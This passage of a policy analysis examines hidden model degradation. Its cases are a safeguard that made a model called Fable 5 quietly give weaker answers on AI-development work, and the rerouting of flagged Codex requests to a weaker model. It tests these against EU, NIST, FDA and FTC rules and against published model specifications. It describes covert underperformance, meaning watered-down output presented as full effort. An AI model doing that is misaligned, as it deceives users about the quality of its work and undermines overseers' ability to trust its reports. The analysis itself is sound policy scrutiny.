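- whether the supplier will give notice before changing any of this

Fable 5's hidden safeguard targeted the development of advanced language models, so it would rarely have affected the reading of bank statements. It might have affected the company's engineers if they used Fable 5 to write code for training their own small language model. A secret safeguard on financial questions would have been much worse, because the company could have tested the system at full strength and sold it without knowing that customers would get weaker performance.

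A supplier that makes fallback visible gives the company what it needs to test its system with the weaker model as well, count how often the switch occurs and declare a combined figure, though the company still has to do that work.

Suppliers can also try to keep their models out of high-risk systems. Under Article 25(2), a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can normally demand documentation and help from the original provider, but not if that provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system in this way. The paragraph on written agreements has no such exception.

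### Guidance and consumer law in the United States

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework lists validity and reliability among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with security and resilience. Its security concerns include the extraction of models or training data through a system's public interface, which misleading outputs are also meant to defend against.

The framework says that organisations often have to trade one characteristic against another. It gives no formula for these choices, but advises organisations to make them openly and in a way they can justify for the particular setting. Degrading outputs without disclosing it is hard to reconcile with this advice. The framework also recommends pairing accuracy figures with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and documenting the test method. A test set that left out the unusual loan applications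 would not represent those conditions.

For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, published draft guidance on AI-enabled software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers:

- test performance on data that represent the intended patients, including relevant subgroups
- describe the device's performance and known limitations in its labelling
- address cybersecurity threats, including theft of the model

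FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but US law separately prohibits misleading labelling, which can include leaving out important facts. If a skin classifier were designed to give false answers about rare melanomas as a defence, its published test results would describe the real device only if the maker had tested it with that defence switched on. The draft guidance treats model theft as a risk to manage, but doesn't suggest misdiagnosing patients to prevent it.

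For products without special regulations, the main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't need to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

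A provider that advertised a model's benchmark scores and then secretly gave some paying customers weaker answers could meet this test. It might reply that it had disclosed the policy somewhere, but under the 1983 statement, fine print may not correct a misleading impression. That matters in a case like Fable 5, where the launch post left out the hidden safeguard. No court has ruled on that case, and Anthropic could point out that its system card was public and that it expected the safeguard to affect very few requests.

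A practice that isn't deceptive can still be unfair. The law defines an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Secrecy makes the injury harder to avoid, but a slightly worse piece of code may not count as substantial injury.

### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also publish their own rules for how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should almost never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by creating a false impression with technically true statements.

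The constitution also allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but says Claude should be open about declining. It treats delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as dishonesty. It tells Claude not to secretly withhold effort on assigned tasks, so that people can oversee AI systems safely. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

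Claude would have been dishonest by these standards if it had chosen on its own to do what the hidden safeguard made Fable 5 do. But the standards apply to Claude's conduct, and Anthropic made the decision. The constitution contains some commitments by Anthropic, mostly about how it will treat Claude, but no promise to customers that every safeguard will be visible.

How much Claude's constitution could have limited the safeguard depends on the method. If Anthropic had only added an instruction to answer badly, the constitution would have given Claude a reason to tell the user that it was holding back. With a steering vector, Claude has no instruction to question. Retraining is harder to separate from the constitution, which has final authority over Anthropic's more specific guidelines and training targets for Claude. An add-on trained to produce weak answers without notice seems to conflict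 with that principle, although customers cannot enforce it.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. Under its February 2025 version, a model should not mislead users by default, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. This includes being truthful about what it did and didn't do. A model that knowingly wrote poor code and presented it as its best work would break this rule. However, explicit instructions from OpenAI, a developer or the user can override the default. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

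The Model Spec also covers only part of what a customer experiences. OpenAI describes it as one element of a wider approach that includes usage policies and monitoring. When OpenAI rerouted flagged Codex requests to a weaker model, users could be mistaken about which model was answering even if neither model's output was deceptive.

The rules a developer publishes for its models may still have some legal force against the developer. Suppose a business chooses a model because the developer has said publicly that it doesn't secretly withhold effort. If the developer then adds a hidden safeguard with the same effect, the FTC could ask whether the statement misled a reasonable customer. The developer could reply that it had described only the model's own choices, but few customers would expect that distinction to matter when they receive a bad answer.
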